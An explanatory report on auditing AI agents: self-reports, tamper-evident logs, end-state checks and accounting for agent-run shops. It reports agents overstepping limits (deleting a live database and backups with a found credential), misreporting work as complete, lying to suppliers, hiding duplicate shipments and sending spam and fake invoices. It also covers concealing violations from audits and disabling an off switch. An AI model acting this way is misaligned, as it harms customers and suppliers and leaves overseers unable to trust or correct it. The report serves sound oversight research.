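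In the PocketOS incident, a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database and its backups in 2026. The agent had instructions not to touch live systems, but then found and used a credential that gave it broad access. The delete command alone would not show this. An investigator would also need the instructions to know what the agent was supposed to do, and the credential's permissions to know what it was able to do.

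The size of a loss also depends on the state of the system, such as whether a backup survives. Jason Lemkin lost mostly time because Replit had kept a snapshot, but at PocketOS the agent reportedly deleted the backups as well.

The distinction also applies to ordinary purchases. If the shop's agent had paid $6 per blank instead of $4, the payment record would show the extra cost. But the overseer would also need to know which prices the agent had seen before it ordered, because a poor decision and an outdated price list need different fixes.

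Leung and colleagues discuss insurance, where a firm has to connect what its system was allowed to do, what it did and what the policy covers. Public incidents illustrate their argument but don't show how often insurers reject claims because evidence is missing.

### What agents report and what they did

When a log has gaps, an overseer may turn to the agent's own summary. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared such self-reports with the final state of a database in simulated customer service. Models from eight families handled airline, retail and telecom requests in 9,876 runs. In one kind of failure, the agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it.

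Advani counted a failed run as a "false success" if the agent claimed in its last message to have completed the task. A text-matching rule classified the messages and agreed with human judgement on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

| | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, as share of failures | False successes, as share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
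| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

Most claims of success were true, because most runs succeeded. But an overseer wants to know how much a claim raises the chance that a particular run succeeded. If agents always claim success when they succeed, a claim in the airline tests was only about 2.2 times as likely after a success as after a failure, which makes it weak evidence. In the telecom tests it was about 30 times as likely. The difference may be because an independent program playing the customer in the telecom tests could check whether the agent's actions had worked, but Advani would need more settings of this kind to be sure.

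The rate was higher in AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks with apps for things like email, payments and shopping. Agents reported success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that ended with an explicit status report. Advani excluded 3,120 runs that ended without one. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, so the figure shouldn't be applied to current agents.

Smyth and colleagues tested newer models on the narrower question of whether the agent had done the work it described. They gave 12 models five jobs reviewing sets of files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. Another model then compared the agent's report with the list of opened files.

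| Outcome | Runs | Share of 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Even if every agent that opened all the files said so, more than half of the claims of a complete review would have been false. Agents that made false claims missed the researchers' planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

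Self-reports can be much more reliable than this. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote code to control robots, and their claims of success were correct in 54 of 55 cases in one set of attempts, 36 of 37 in another and 30 of 34 in a third. Their instructions were to judge the result from camera images and the robot's condition. An overseer should measure the error rate on the agent's own kind of work, because a rate from airline bookings or robots may not apply.

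Asking another model to read the transcript is not a reliable substitute for checking the result. Advani tried five models as judges and measured how well they ranked false successes above true ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No judge exceeded 0.65 in the customer-service tests, even when given the full task description. Confident closing messages misled them. A simple program based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

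Training can make an agent's self-reports worse when the grader rewards false reports as much as truthful ones. In a case from *EnvOpt* (2026), a tool rejected an agent's attempt to deliver some audio clips. The agent admitted the error in one run and falsely claimed in another that it had delivered the clips. Both runs received the full reward because the automatic grader checked only the final state.

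Penalizing a model for what it writes about its work could do similar harm. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of those it takes. An overseer who counts only the mentions would see an improvement in both cases.

### Who writes the log

Engineers can protect a log against later changes in several ways. An append-only log doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a code calculated from the entry before it, so a change to one entry breaks the links that follow. A digital signature lets outsiders check the log without relying on the system that produced it.

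If someone changed Monday's $400 order to $40 in a hash-chained log, the hashes would no longer match. But if the harness had never logged the order, the chain would link the entries before and after it and pass every check. An entry that was false when it was written would also pass.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, then made aider omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log can still omit an event even when proof of the log is sent to an outside party.

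Careful reading didn't help much either. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked models and people which logs someone had changed:

| Reader | Altered logs detected | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

They then compared each log with a ledger kept outside the harness, which recorded both the messages between harness and model and the harness's actions on its surroundings. They counted entries found only in the ledger as omissions and entries found only in the log as inventions. In one set of runs, with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

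The problem is probably less common in practice than in these tests. Of 365 unaltered logs, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. However, a reader cannot tell from a log alone whether it is one of the 33.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that an auditor can't decide a claim from the records if two possible histories would leave those same records and the claim is true in only one of them. In one of its examples, an agent's log shows three emails and an independent mail gateway shows four. Without the gateway's records, an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had sent three emails or four. Someone who has only balances faces the same difficulty with a loop of transactions that returns every balance to its starting value.

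A log entry that marks an action as approved may prove only that the agent's interface registered a confirmation from some account. The owner may never have seen the request. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) therefore grades audits by how independent the auditor, the auditor's AI model and the evidence are. It also warns that more durable records mean keeping more personal data, and suggests keeping the strongest protection for the records that a conclusion depends on.

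The shop's bank, supplier, printer and AI provider already keep independent records, but none of them shows the wet blanks.

### Audits when an agent can conceal

The gaps described so far could all have been accidental. Economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden have modeled an agent that may take an unauthorized action and spend effort concealing it. Nordqvist's *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (2026) reports that the model's provider sets the agent's objective and decides when to inspect its work. More frequent audits deter some violations, but they give agents that still break the rules a stronger reason to conceal what they did.

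An overseer can therefore misread audit results. If audits find half as many violations as last year, the agents may be breaking the rules less often or hiding more of their violations.

In the model, infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of a violation survives attempts at concealment, the agent doesn't know in advance which actions the provider will audit, and the provider can set a large enough penalty.

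Penalties deter an agent less when evidence of its violations can be lost. Suppose an unauthorized purchase is worth 1 point to an agent, the overseer audits one purchase in ten, and a proven violation carries a penalty of 20 points. If evidence always survives, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, and the purchase isn't worthwhile. If evidence survives only a quarter of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 points, and the agent gains by breaking the rule. Raising the penalty to 50 points would bring the expected penalty to 1.25 points and restore the deterrent, but no penalty is large enough if evidence never survives.

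Gans and Holden also consider a task that the agent can't complete within the rules. If the agent earns credit only for completion, and the worst penalty is losing that credit, it has nothing to lose by trying something unauthorized. Giving credit for stopping and reporting the problem gives it something to lose. In the shop, an owner who rewarded the agent only for selling all 60 printed shirts would give it a reason to invent the last 20 sales. Also giving credit for an honest report of 40 would weaken that reason.

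Gans and Holden derived these predictions from a theory and have not tested them on working agents. But their conclusion about evidence agrees with Dai and colleagues' experiments, which involved no strategic agent. In both cases, an audit depends on a record that the audited party did not write and cannot remove.

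## Checking the end state: software tests and agents that run shops

Snapshots of a system taken before and after an agent works on it can serve as independent evidence if someone other than the agent makes and keeps them. The overseer compares the two snapshots, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's log or closing message. Developers test agents this way on small databases, and similar checks of the end state are now used to judge how well agents have run simulated and real shops.

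### Comparing two snapshots

Before the run, the tester lists the changes that the task requires (R) and the changes that it permits (P), which include the required ones. Every other change is forbidden. After the run, a program finds D, the set of all differences between the snapshots, and applies two conditions:

```
pass if  R ⊆ D     every required change happened
and      D ⊆ P     nothing changed that should have stayed the same
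```

Suppose Ana Kim has ordered a medium shirt from the T-shirt shop and writes to ask for a large instead. The agent changes the size on every open order under the name Kim, but two customers have that surname.

| Record | Before | After | Status of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 31 (Ana Kim), size | M | L | Required |
| Order 31, last edited | Mon 10:02 | Tue 15:40 | Permitted |
| Order 58 (Joon Kim), size | M | L | Forbidden |
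| Order 58, last edited | Mon 16:20 | Tue 15:40 | Forbidden |

A test that checked only order 31 would pass this run, and the agent could truthfully report that it had changed Ana Kim's order. The full comparison fails the run because of order 58. P has to be wider than R because the database updates an order's editing time whenever anyone edits the order. A tester who permitted only the change of size would therefore fail every correct run.

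Two benchmarks from 2024 made this method common. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. A program compares the final database with a single goal state, so R and P are the same, and also checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task called for. *AppWorld* (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2024) simulates nine everyday apps and has separate checks for each task. The checks accept different routes to a result and also look for collateral damage, such as the change to order 58.

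GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, solved fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks. In AppWorld it solved about 49% of the normal tasks and 30% of the harder ones. Agents passed between 78% and 89% of the customer-service runs that Advani examined in 2026, depending on the industry. The models and tasks differed, so comparing these results gives only a rough measure of progress.

An average success rate can also hide unreliable work. Yao and colleagues gave agents the same task several times and measured how often they solved it every time. In the online shop, GPT-4o succeeded in all eight attempts at a task less than 25% of the time. An owner whose agent handles the same kind of request every day would learn more from this rate than from the average.

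Benchmarks for coding agents apply the two conditions in another form. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software. Each problem has some tests that fail before the repair and must pass afterwards, which corresponds to R. Other tests pass before the repair and must still pass afterwards, to check that it hasn't broken the rest of the program.

### When the end state misleads

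Some tasks require no change. If a customer asks for a refund that the airline's policy forbids, the correct end state is the starting state, and an agent that never replies will reach it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that did nothing passed 19 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks (38%). An agent that scored 50% might therefore have solved only six of the 31 tasks that needed some action. Testers can publish the idle agent's score next to the others, or check more strictly that the customer got the right answer.

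Other tasks have several acceptable end states, and a comparison with one goal state will reject the rest. The airline-policy loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found is an example. Tests that check for particular conditions are more flexible but can still be too narrow. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct repairs. Zhu and colleagues found that some tests in the same benchmark were too weak to detect a wrong repair.

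A snapshot also covers only the system that the tester copied. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 spam emails, and one recipient complained publicly. Comparing the agents' bank balances would not reveal these emails.

Comparing two snapshots can also miss harm that occurs between them. One of the seven agents, which ran on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for work it had not done. The seven agents' fake invoices came to $12,431, and Bottleneck Labs reports that all were voided immediately. An accrual-based snapshot taken before they were voided would have shown $12,431 owed to the agents, and one taken afterwards would have shown none of it. If the shop's agent deleted the order database at noon and restored it at two, snapshots from the morning and evening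 would match, even though customers who tried to order in between would have gone elsewhere.

More frequent snapshots shorten the period in which this can happen. Many databases also keep a log of every change. If the agent cannot edit that log, an overseer can use it to find a deletion that someone later reversed.

### Two ways to score a simulated shop

Running a business has no single correct end state, so a tester has to decide what to count. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent ordered goods by email, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day. The score was its final net worth, which they defined as the sum of three items:

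- cash in hand
- cash that the agent had not yet collected from the machine
- unsold goods, at the wholesale price the agent had paid

This rule counts an agent's stock but not its debts. It also leaves out goods that the agent has paid for but not yet received. If the cost of stock includes printing, the rule would put the T-shirt shop's gain at $180, because it would leave out the unpaid computing bill.

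| What counts | Opening | Closing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | $1,000 | $930 | −$70 |
| Cash and stock at cost | $1,200 | $1,380 | +$180 |
| Cash and stock at cost, minus debts | $1,200 | $1,350 | +$150 |

The benchmark's results differed greatly depending on whether success was measured by cash or net worth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218, followed by o3-mini with $907. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, ended with $844. Net worth rose in seven of the ten runs by the two leading models, but only one of the ten ended with more than $500 in cash.

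In a different run, the one with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low, although it already had stock in storage. Backlund and Petersson see this as a sign of some mismanagement. Valuing stock at wholesale cost hides the mistake, because an agent's score doesn't fall even if it spends all its cash on goods that nobody will buy.

The runs also covered different lengths of time, so two final net worths may not be results for the same period. Each run stopped after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. An agent that used more messages per day had fewer days to sell.

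Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* corrects this by running for one simulated year and scoring only the final bank balance. The agent's instructions state that unrealized profits don't count. Since the agent starts with cash and no stock, the result is like that of an owner who closes the business after a year and throws away whatever is left. Hoarding stock or leaving coins in the machine no longer raises the score.

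However, a rule suited to a business that is closing can reward decisions that would damage one that will keep operating. Suppose the T-shirt shop's agent sold its remaining 100 shirts to a dealer for $1 each on Saturday evening. The bank balance would rise to $1,030, so the week's score would improve from −$70 to +$30. With stock valued at cost and debts subtracted, the same sale would turn the $150 gain into a $200 loss. An agent can also raise its final balance by not restocking in the last weeks or by leaving bills unpaid until after the deadline.

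These were the highest average balances in late September 2026, from the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the $500 start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 22 times |
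| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 19 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |

These are all large gains, but according to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 a year, about four times the best model's balance. That figure is not the result of a person's attempt.

The cost of computing changes the comparison between models. A simulated year cost $810 in real fees to the AI provider with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If an owner had to pay these fees out of the simulated sales, Astra's lead over Sol would shrink from $1,087 to $381. This subtraction may count some computing twice. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* lists a cost of $100 per million output tokens in the agent's instructions, so the balance may already include a charge for computing.

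A bank balance also rises when an agent keeps money or goods that it owes to someone else. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and that Grok 4.7's notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 refused refunds to customers. If a supplier sends the T-shirt shop a second box of 100 blanks by mistake, proper accounts add $400 to stock and $400 to debts, since the shop has to return the blanks or pay for them. The Vending-Bench 2 rule leaves out the debt, so the proceeds from selling the shirts look like profit.

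Lies to suppliers are even harder to detect from the end state. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. To avoid counting honest mistakes, Andon Labs called a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. That judgement requires the trajectory, because the final balance would show, at most, that the agent had bought its goods cheaply.

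*AutoVend* (2026) likewise argues that final outcomes do little to explain why agents succeed or fail. It describes newer simulations meant to make the reasons clearer. Business Arena, for example, has agents run a cross-border online shop and attributes gains and losses to individual actions. E-Commerce Bench has up to four shops that share a warehouse, and it scores different areas of the business separately.

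### Project Vend

A simulation can record every payment and item of stock, but real shops run by agents have produced much poorer financial records. In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic reported that the shop didn't make money, and published a chart of its net value over time but no balance sheet.

Most of the losses came from pricing. The agent offered metal cubes below cost because it hadn't looked up the price. Customers talked it into discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic's employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all its customers. For a time it directed payments to an account that didn't exist, which could make a shop lose goods without being paid for them.

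A customer offered the agent $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. This was one of its worst decisions, as it may have passed up a profit of about $85. The missed profit would not appear in any accounts because the agent's financial position did not change.

Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in net value to the purchase of many metal cubes that the agent was then going to sell at a loss. If the cubes were valued at what the agent paid for them, buying them would have left net value unchanged, and the loss would have appeared only as they sold. So either the chart uses a different valuation method, or the fall came from the later sales. Without knowing which, a reader can't compare the chart with a Vending-Bench score.

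The published record of the agent's costs is also incomplete. Andon Labs charged it by the hour for physical work such as restocking, but the published instructions have a placeholder instead of the rate. Questions to the staff were free. Andon Labs also acted as the shop's wholesaler, so the agent's purchase prices came from a partner in the experiment. Anthropic doesn't report the cost of computing.

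The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and new procedures required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. This is good evidence of improvement, but the published profits combine all locations, so one machine could have been losing money while the total showed a profit.

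Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the first from being so generous. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. An overseer who counted only discounts would have overestimated the savings. Store credits are especially easy to miss because they cost nothing when the agent issues them, but the shop then owes its customers goods.

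The chief executive's self-reports also contained errors. One message gave revenue as $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, and the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The gap was actually $12,350.80, a small difference of $63.55 that an overseer could find by subtracting the revenue from the target.

People helped the shop in ways its accounts didn't record. Anthropic acknowledges "a great deal of human support", including deliveries, restocking and rescuing the agents from awkward deals with customers. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to sell engraved tungsten cubes at a profit. If the shop didn't pay for the machine, Andon Labs subsidized part of that profit. Staff also reported seeing people take goods from the fridge without paying, and only a stock count could establish how much was missing.

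### From office machines to a café and a store

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines at AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report* (2025) gives total sales of more than $14,000 but not total costs. It concludes that no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly intervened.

In one episode in the report, the size of the loss depends on how store credit is valued. During a "Happy Hour", an agent agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs calls this a direct loss of $49,000, which is the face value of the remaining credit before a small deduction for other orders. If the goods had cost the shop half their selling price, honoring the credit would have cost about $24,500.

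In its summary, the agent described the $1,000 as a major cash injection, although the customer had paid with the shop's credit. After someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent sought advice from Andon Labs and eventually cancelled the orders. The final loss depends on whether the shop also withdrew the credit. If it did, the accounts might look almost the same before and after the episode.

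Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agent in their newsroom. According to Slashdot, the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. An earlier Slashdot headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI-generated summary that covers machines in offices and newsrooms, reports a loss of more than $1,000. The two figures may cover different periods or machines, or value the free goods differently.

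Reports of the office machine's later success contain even less to check. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June that the machine had been doing so well after six months that it became boring, and that humans probably couldn't do much better. This is a company's description of its own product, though it may be true of a small office shop. A reader would need the staff and computing costs to work out whether the machine makes a profit.

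Press coverage of the café in Stockholm was contradictory. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, May 12, 2026) described it as heading out of business, and three days later PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The early sales alone could suggest a boom, even though the budget had fallen by much more. Some of that fall was due to setup costs, so it did not necessarily mean the café was failing.

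The agent spent some of the money on supplies that the café may never finish. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu required. Andon Labs' Hanna Petersson suggested that the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its context window. A café will eventually use 6,000 napkins, but the tomatoes, like the eggs it couldn't cook, are worth less to it than they cost.

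The café was losing money on the days Tuutti described, because token costs matched or exceeded its takings and left nothing for ingredients, wages or rent. The size of the loss is uncertain without figures for those other costs and for the café's stock and debts at both dates.

The agent running Andon Market, Andon Labs' store in San Francisco, had spent about $13,000 at an early stage, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. By September 2026, revenue was far below the cost of tokens. The cash balance doesn't show how much went on tokens, wages, rent and stock, or whether Andon Labs paid for some of these separately. It also doesn't reflect the company's three-year lease, which might leave it owing a large part of the rent if the store closed early.

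In *On Running a Real Business*, the store's agent reported after 13 days that revenue was growing and that it had secured consignment deals. Goods on consignment belong to the supplier until a customer buys them, so a count of what the store owns would have to exclude any on its shelves. Growing revenue also doesn't rule out a growing loss.

Human labor is a large part of this business. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, "It's almost like I'm running the store". If the clerks correct the agent's mistakes, their wages pay for some management as well as physical work. An owner would have to separate those two costs to work out what the agent saved.

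### Businesses that lasted three days

Bottleneck Labs' experiments make the cost of computing easier to see. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a small iPhone app for 24 hours. Its funds fell by $99.50, from $350.00 to $250.50, but the headline loss was $447. The other $347.50 was probably the cost of computing, since the agent processed 320.7 million input tokens. The app gained five users and no revenue.

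The seven agents in the company's later test also earned nothing. They spent $360 on real-world transactions and about $2,800 on computing, so their bank statements would have shown only about a ninth of the total cost. Most of them chose to sleep much of the time. One slept for more than 40 hours in a row, which didn't help its business but probably reduced its computing bill.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested newer models with more money. Three models each devised and started five businesses, which sold things like funeral programs and messages from Santa. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and the agents could not get human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The businesses launched on November 30, 2026, and all 15 lost money.

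| Model | Sales | Smallest and largest loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $18 and $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $95 and $503 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $130 and $311 | $256 |

The benchmark ranks models by profit, so Astra ranked first without selling anything. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) that Claude's businesses took in $698. Together, the businesses lost $1,013, which implies costs of about $1,711.

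Astra spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, leaving $24 of the average loss for everything else. That would be very little for 77 hours of computing unless the agents were mostly idle, so the published losses may leave computing out. If they do, including it could change the ranking, because a model that did more for its customers probably used more tokens.

An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses. Andon Labs reported that Astra had concluded that doing nothing was the most profitable option, but thought this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data. The short trial makes the conclusion hard to judge. An advertisement's cost counted as soon as it ran, but if someone saw it on the last day and ordered the following week, the sale would not have counted.

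## How much of the change was due to the agent

Andon Labs' 15 businesses did worse than an agent that spent nothing. That comparison needed a baseline, which is an alternative course of events to set against what happened. The balance equation doesn't supply one, because it accounts for how a position changed but not for how it would have changed without the agent.

Even complete and accurate accounts don't show how much of a change was due to the agent. The T-shirt shop gained $150 in the week the agent ran it. If it gained $120 in an ordinary week under the previous manager, the agent added only $30.

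### Three baselines and where they mislead

AI researchers met this problem while trying to stop agents from doing incidental damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

```
total reward = task reward − β × deviation of the current state from the baseline state
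```

The number β sets how much side effects matter compared with the task. An agent trained this way does whatever lowers the penalty, so a poor baseline leads to odd behavior. An overseer who judged an agent by that baseline would give it the wrong credit or blame.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the restaurant differs from its starting state, even though the agent did nothing. Under two of the three penalties they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt to prevent this change. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, point out that this baseline would even penalize an agent for the movement of a clock's hands.

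The inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing from the start. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. With most versions of the penalty for deviations, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

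Turner and colleagues therefore introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent no longer gains by undoing the rescue, but a simple version of this comparison misses delayed effects. In one of their tests, the agent would be shut down unless it disabled its off switch within two steps. Disabling it at the first step carried only a small penalty, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the second. With their usual settings, the penalty before scaling was 1, and the agent disabled the switch. Comparing the action with being shut down would have made the penalty 250.

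Both teams deal with delayed effects by simulating what would follow if the agent did nothing after either choice. This method still fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it stopped steering at any moment, the car would crash, so the simulated baseline always includes a crash and the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

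### Measuring the distance from a baseline

An overseer also has to decide what counts as a large deviation. One measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but it treats one broken vase like a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many possibilities the agent has closed off:

```
relative reachability penalty = average over all states s of
                                max( R(baseline → s) − R(current → s), 0 )
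```

R is how easily the agent can reach state s, from 0 if it can't to 1 if it is already there. Turner and colleagues use a broader measure, the change in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. Their measure counts increases as well as decreases, because an agent that avoids being shut down becomes better able to pursue other goals.

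These measures can detect changes that net worth misses. If the shop's agent spent all its cash on blanks at the usual price, net worth with stock valued at cost would stay the same, but the owner could no longer pay the printer. However, both teams tested their measures in tiny simulated worlds, and comparing every pair of states is impractical in anything larger. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the strength of a penalty like Turner and colleagues' while the agent runs, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. A shop owner could at least list a few things that must remain possible, such as paying the printer or returning unsold stock, and check them at the end of the week.

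### The shop's gain under different baselines

The agent's contribution to the week depends on the alternative:

| Baseline | Closing net worth in that case | Agent's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $1,200 | +$150 |
| Shop closed all week, ten blanks get wet anyway | $1,160 | +$190 |
| Previous manager, ordinary week | $1,320 | +$30 |

The closed-shop figure depends on what caused the damage. Suppose the agent's Monday order filled the shelves, so some boxes were on the floor when the rain came in. If the shop had been closed, it would have lost nothing, and the agent's contribution would be $150. A stepwise comparison made right after the order would have shown no harm, and by the time it rained, the boxes on the floor would have been part of the baseline.

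The last row is the relevant one for an owner choosing between the agent and the manager, provided both figures cover the same costs. If the $120 was calculated before subtracting the manager's wages, the agent's advantage is much larger than $30.

The comparison should also assume the same outside conditions for both weeks. Saturday's $1 fall in the price of blanks cut the agent's gain to $50, $70 less than the manager's in an ordinary week, but it would have cut the manager's gain too. If the manager had also held 100 shirts by then, the manager's gain would have fallen from $120 to $20, leaving the agent $30 ahead. If the manager had held only 40, it would have fallen to $80, leaving the agent $30 behind, and the overseer could fairly attribute part of the loss to the agent's decision to hold so much stock.

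### The cost of trades that never happened

Trading firms use a paper portfolio as the baseline for the narrower question of how well someone carried out a decision to trade. It assumes that every trade the investor decided on took place at once, at the market price and without fees, whereas the hypothetical profit that banks calculate assumes that nobody traded that day. The difference between the paper portfolio's return and the real one is called the implementation shortfall, a term André Perold introduced in *The Implementation Shortfall* (1988).

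The difference between returns on paper and returns from actual trades can be large. *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management* (Leinweber, 2002) compares the portfolio recommended in the Value Line investment newsletter with a real fund that made the same trades slightly later. From 1979 to 1991, the recommended portfolio returned 26.2% a year and the fund 16.1%. Over 12 years at those rates, $1,000 would grow to about $16,300 in the recommended portfolio and $6,000 in the fund.

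*Effective Trade Execution* (2012) gives Perold's measure as a formula, which for a purchase is:

```
shortfall = shares bought × (average price paid − price at decision)
          + shares not bought × (final price − price at decision)
          + fees
```

Suppose an agent decides to buy 1,000 shares at $20. It buys 600 at an average of $20.20, pays $12 in fees and gives up on the rest as the price climbs to $21.

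| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Paper profit | 1,000 × $1.00 | $1,000 |
| Real profit | 600 × $0.80 − $12 | $468 |
| **Shortfall** | | **$532** |
| Cost of paying more than $20 | 600 × $0.20 | $120 |
| Cost of the shares not bought | 400 × $1.00 | $400 |
| Fees | | $12 |

The agent's transaction log would show 600 shares, the fees and a profit of $468. Even a complete transaction log would omit the $400, because it didn't come from a transaction. To calculate it, the overseer needs to know how many shares the agent meant to buy, the price when it decided and the price at the end. A trajectory may contain the first two. It may also contain the $100 offer for a six-pack that Anthropic's shopkeeping agent did not take up, which a transaction log would omit too.

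The cost of not trading can also be negative. If the price had fallen to $19, the agent would have saved $400 by not buying the last 400 shares. The measure therefore mixes skill with luck, and for a single order luck may account for most of the result. It also doesn't measure whether buying was a good decision, so an agent that picks a terrible share and buys it efficiently has almost no shortfall.

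The agent may not have caused all of the shortfall. Suppose the price rose from $20 to $20.15 while the agent waited for its owner's approval. Of the $120 in extra purchase costs, $90 would then come from the delay and only $30 from the agent's trading. *Effective Trade Execution* describes an extension of the formula that counts such delays separately. *David vs Goliath (You against the Markets)* (2016) instead separates price changes caused by the trader's own orders from those caused by everyone else's.

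A paper portfolio can also be an unfair baseline because nobody could have achieved its returns. In a classroom example by Hasbrouck (2018), a strategy earns $2.00 on paper and $1.70 in practice, partly because it assumes trades at closing prices, which are unavailable once the market has closed. Patton and Weller (2018) estimate that mutual funds earned 7.2% to 7.6% a year less than paper strategies that buy recent winners and sell recent losers. About half of the gap arose because the funds could not sell borrowed shares. An overseer who used such a baseline for an agent under the same restriction would blame the agent for a shortfall that the restriction caused.

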